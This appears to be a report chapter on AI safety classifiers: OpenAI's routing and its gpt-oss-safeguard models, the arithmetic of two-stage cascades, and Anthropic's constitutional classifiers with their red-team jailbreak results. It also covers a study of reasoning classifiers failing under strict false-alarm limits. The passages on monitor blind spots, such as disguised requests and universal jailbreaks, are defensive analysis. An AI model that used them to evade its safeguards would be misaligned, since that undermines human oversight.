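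Users noticed the switching in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that routing worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying customers were angry because they couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had designed the router for a much broader audience than the enthusiasts who complained, and that most users never explore the model choices.

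OpenAI soon stopped using reasoning models for this purpose. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 3 October it updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and began routing these conversations to it. OpenAI said that Instant now did "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on such messages and could help people sooner. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. That figure compares the default model with its earlier version, so it doesn't show how close Instant came to the reasoning model. If OpenAI's assessment is right, better training achieved the improvement the company had wanted from extra thinking.

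Since then, the model and the user have taken over more of the choice. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* describes a fast model that decides for itself when to think. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026 list reasoning levels for GPT-6 from Instant to Extra High. The company's model notes up to August 2026 don't mention a return to reasoning models for sensitive conversations.

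OpenAI also changes how long its models think at a given setting. In January 2026, it shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting as well, then restored it on 4 February. Results from a safety test run at a named setting may therefore no longer apply a month later.

### The arithmetic of two stages

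Suppose a cheap check uses 1% as much computation as the main model, a costly check uses 50%, and the cheap check escalates 5% of traffic to the costly one. Then

total cost = 1% + (5% × 50%) = 3.5%

Running the costly check on everything would cost 50%. The drawback is that the pair blocks a request only if both checks flag it. If each catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees, then

share caught = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90%

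The second check, which uses more computation than the first, can only catch harmful requests that the first check escalates. If the first check catches only 70% of harmful requests, the pair can't catch more than 70%, even if the second check is perfect. The first check therefore has to escalate anything even slightly suspicious, which increases the total computation. The table shows this trade-off with invented figures and assumes that the second check always catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives.

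| Traffic escalated | Harmful requests caught by the cheap check | Total cost | Harmful requests caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 2% | 76% |
| 5% | 95% | 3.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 99% | 11% | 94% |
| All, with no cheap check | – | 50% | 95% |

The lightweight check can raise many false alarms because they use extra computation but don't cause refusals. If it escalates 5% of harmless requests and the more compute-intensive check wrongly flags one in 100 of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests.

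The 90% figure may be slightly too low. The low-compute check probably catches the more obvious requests, so the high-compute check may catch more than 95% of those. Disguised requests are still the weak point because the low-compute check may not escalate them.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The classifiers mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

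*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The previous-generation system checks the prompt and the response separately, while the exchange classifier reads them together. The two-stage cascade puts a classifier about a third of the size in front of a newer exchange classifier. The production system replaces that small classifier with a probe that reads the answering model's internal activations.

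| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The production system's figure of 3.5 is relative to the previous generation's computation, so its match with the example above is a coincidence. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the main model's computation.

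In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier reads everything and the larger one reads about 10% of traffic. This takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the computation of running the larger classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. Further reductions had to come from a first check that uses less computation. A probe uses far less because it reuses activations the answering model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

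The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the original exchange classifier, but not all of that saving came from having two stages. A newer model and a more efficient pipeline would have cut computation threefold without the first stage.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe missed fewer harmful responses than the small classifier and almost as few as the larger one. Its scores also matched the larger classifier's less closely than the small classifier's did, which makes it useful as a second opinion. The production system therefore judges escalated exchanges by a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In 2025, Anthropic had similarly found that a detector that added one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased computation by about 25%.

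The probe keeps monitoring the exchange while the model writes its answer, so it can escalate if harm becomes visible only partway through. This could help detect implied aims like those in Fu and colleagues' tests, which a router might miss if it checks only the user's message.

In December 2025, the production system escalated about 5.5% of real traffic and would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Anthropic describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is only about a third from the last-generation system in the table, and the exchange classifier alone refused less than the production system. The 0.05% covers all traffic, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

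The evidence on robustness is more limited than the evidence on cost. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system with a set of eight questions. They counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The production system had the lowest rate, with only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the last generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, which is somewhat stronger evidence of an improvement. The questions and rewards also changed between some tests, and the systems guarded different models.

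None of the paid attackers found a way to get all eight answers from the production system at that level of detail. Experts outside the paid programme did find such universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Classifiers that reason from a written policy

The check that uses more computation can itself be a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. An ordinary classifier learns the policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so developers must retrain it when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they can just edit the policy. This could help with requests that are hard to judge because the rules are new or make fine distinctions.

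OpenAI uses a similar internal model, called Safety Reasoner, as the more compute-intensive stage of a cascade. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out content on the topic for Safety Reasoner to review, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter has to escalate a biology student's homework along with an attack, so this approach may use more computation on harmless requests. In some product launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation. Sometimes the review runs in parallel with the answer, so OpenAI can still step in without making users wait.

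OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and get every label right. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20b succeeded on 43.6% of texts, the much larger GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. GPT-OSS-20B, the ordinary model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, succeeded on 32.1%. All four are reasoning models, so the gaps show the value of specialised training and don't measure what reasoning adds. OpenAI also found that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

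### When harmful requests are rare

Most people who use a chatbot never ask for anything dangerous, so false alarms matter much more than they seem to in a balanced test. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. It classifies about 99% of all requests correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of the requests it flags are harmful.

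A cascade helps because harmful requests make up a larger share of the requests that reach the second, more compute-intensive check. If the first check escalates 50,000 of the million requests, including 95 of the harmful ones, about one in 526 of the escalated requests is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 originally. With the same error rates as before, the second check would flag 90 harmful requests and 499 harmless ones, so about 15% of its flags would be correct. The real share would probably be lower, because the harmless requests that reach the second check already looked suspicious.

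### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

A classifier usually gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system flags the text. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harmful texts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning affects this trade-off. They trained Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe prompts and responses, then tested it on nine datasets with and without reasoning before the verdict.

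| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Harmful texts caught with 5% false alarms | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Harmful texts caught with 3% false alarms | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Harmful texts caught with 1% false alarms | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Harmful texts caught with 0.1% false alarms | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning improved average accuracy but made the classifier catch far fewer harmful texts when false alarms were strictly limited. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which would mean about 153,000 false alarms in the example of a million requests. If false alarms were limited to 1% of safe requests, both versions would wrongly flag about 10,000, but the reasoning version would catch only 14 of the 100 harmful requests, while the version without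 reasoning would catch 40.

The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the model's score. In one example, an untrained version of the model initially gave a safe message a 9% chance of being unsafe, but raised this to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Scores for other false alarms tended to rise too as the reasoning continued. A threshold of 0.8 can separate a harmless message that scores 0.7 from a harmful one that scores 0.9, but no threshold can separate them if reasoning raises both scores to 0.99.

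Eight other models, with no special training for the task, showed the same weakness. At a 1% false-alarm rate, all eight caught a smaller average share of harmful texts with reasoning than without it, by between 2 and 24 percentage points. Reasoning improved accuracy less reliably. Two models became less accurate, and only the smallest gained more than 3 points.

Labelling errors in the datasets could exaggerate the effect. If 2% of the texts labelled safe are actually unsafe, a classifier that correctly gives them very high scores will exceed a 1% limit on false alarms unless its threshold is extremely high. Such errors would penalize a more confident classifier more. Chegini and colleagues did not relabel the texts to check this.

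They found a partial remedy in averaging the scores with and without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average was 82.2% accurate on the safety datasets and caught 33.0% of harmful texts at a 1% false alarm rate. Reasoning alone was 81.8% accurate and caught 24.1%, while the model without reasoning was 80.5% accurate and caught 36.1%. Averaging saves no computation if the classifier reasons about every text. A developer could instead score every request without reasoning and average in a score with reasoning only for suspicious ones, much as Anthropic combines its probe with a larger classifier. In the example above, that would limit reasoning to 5% of traffic.
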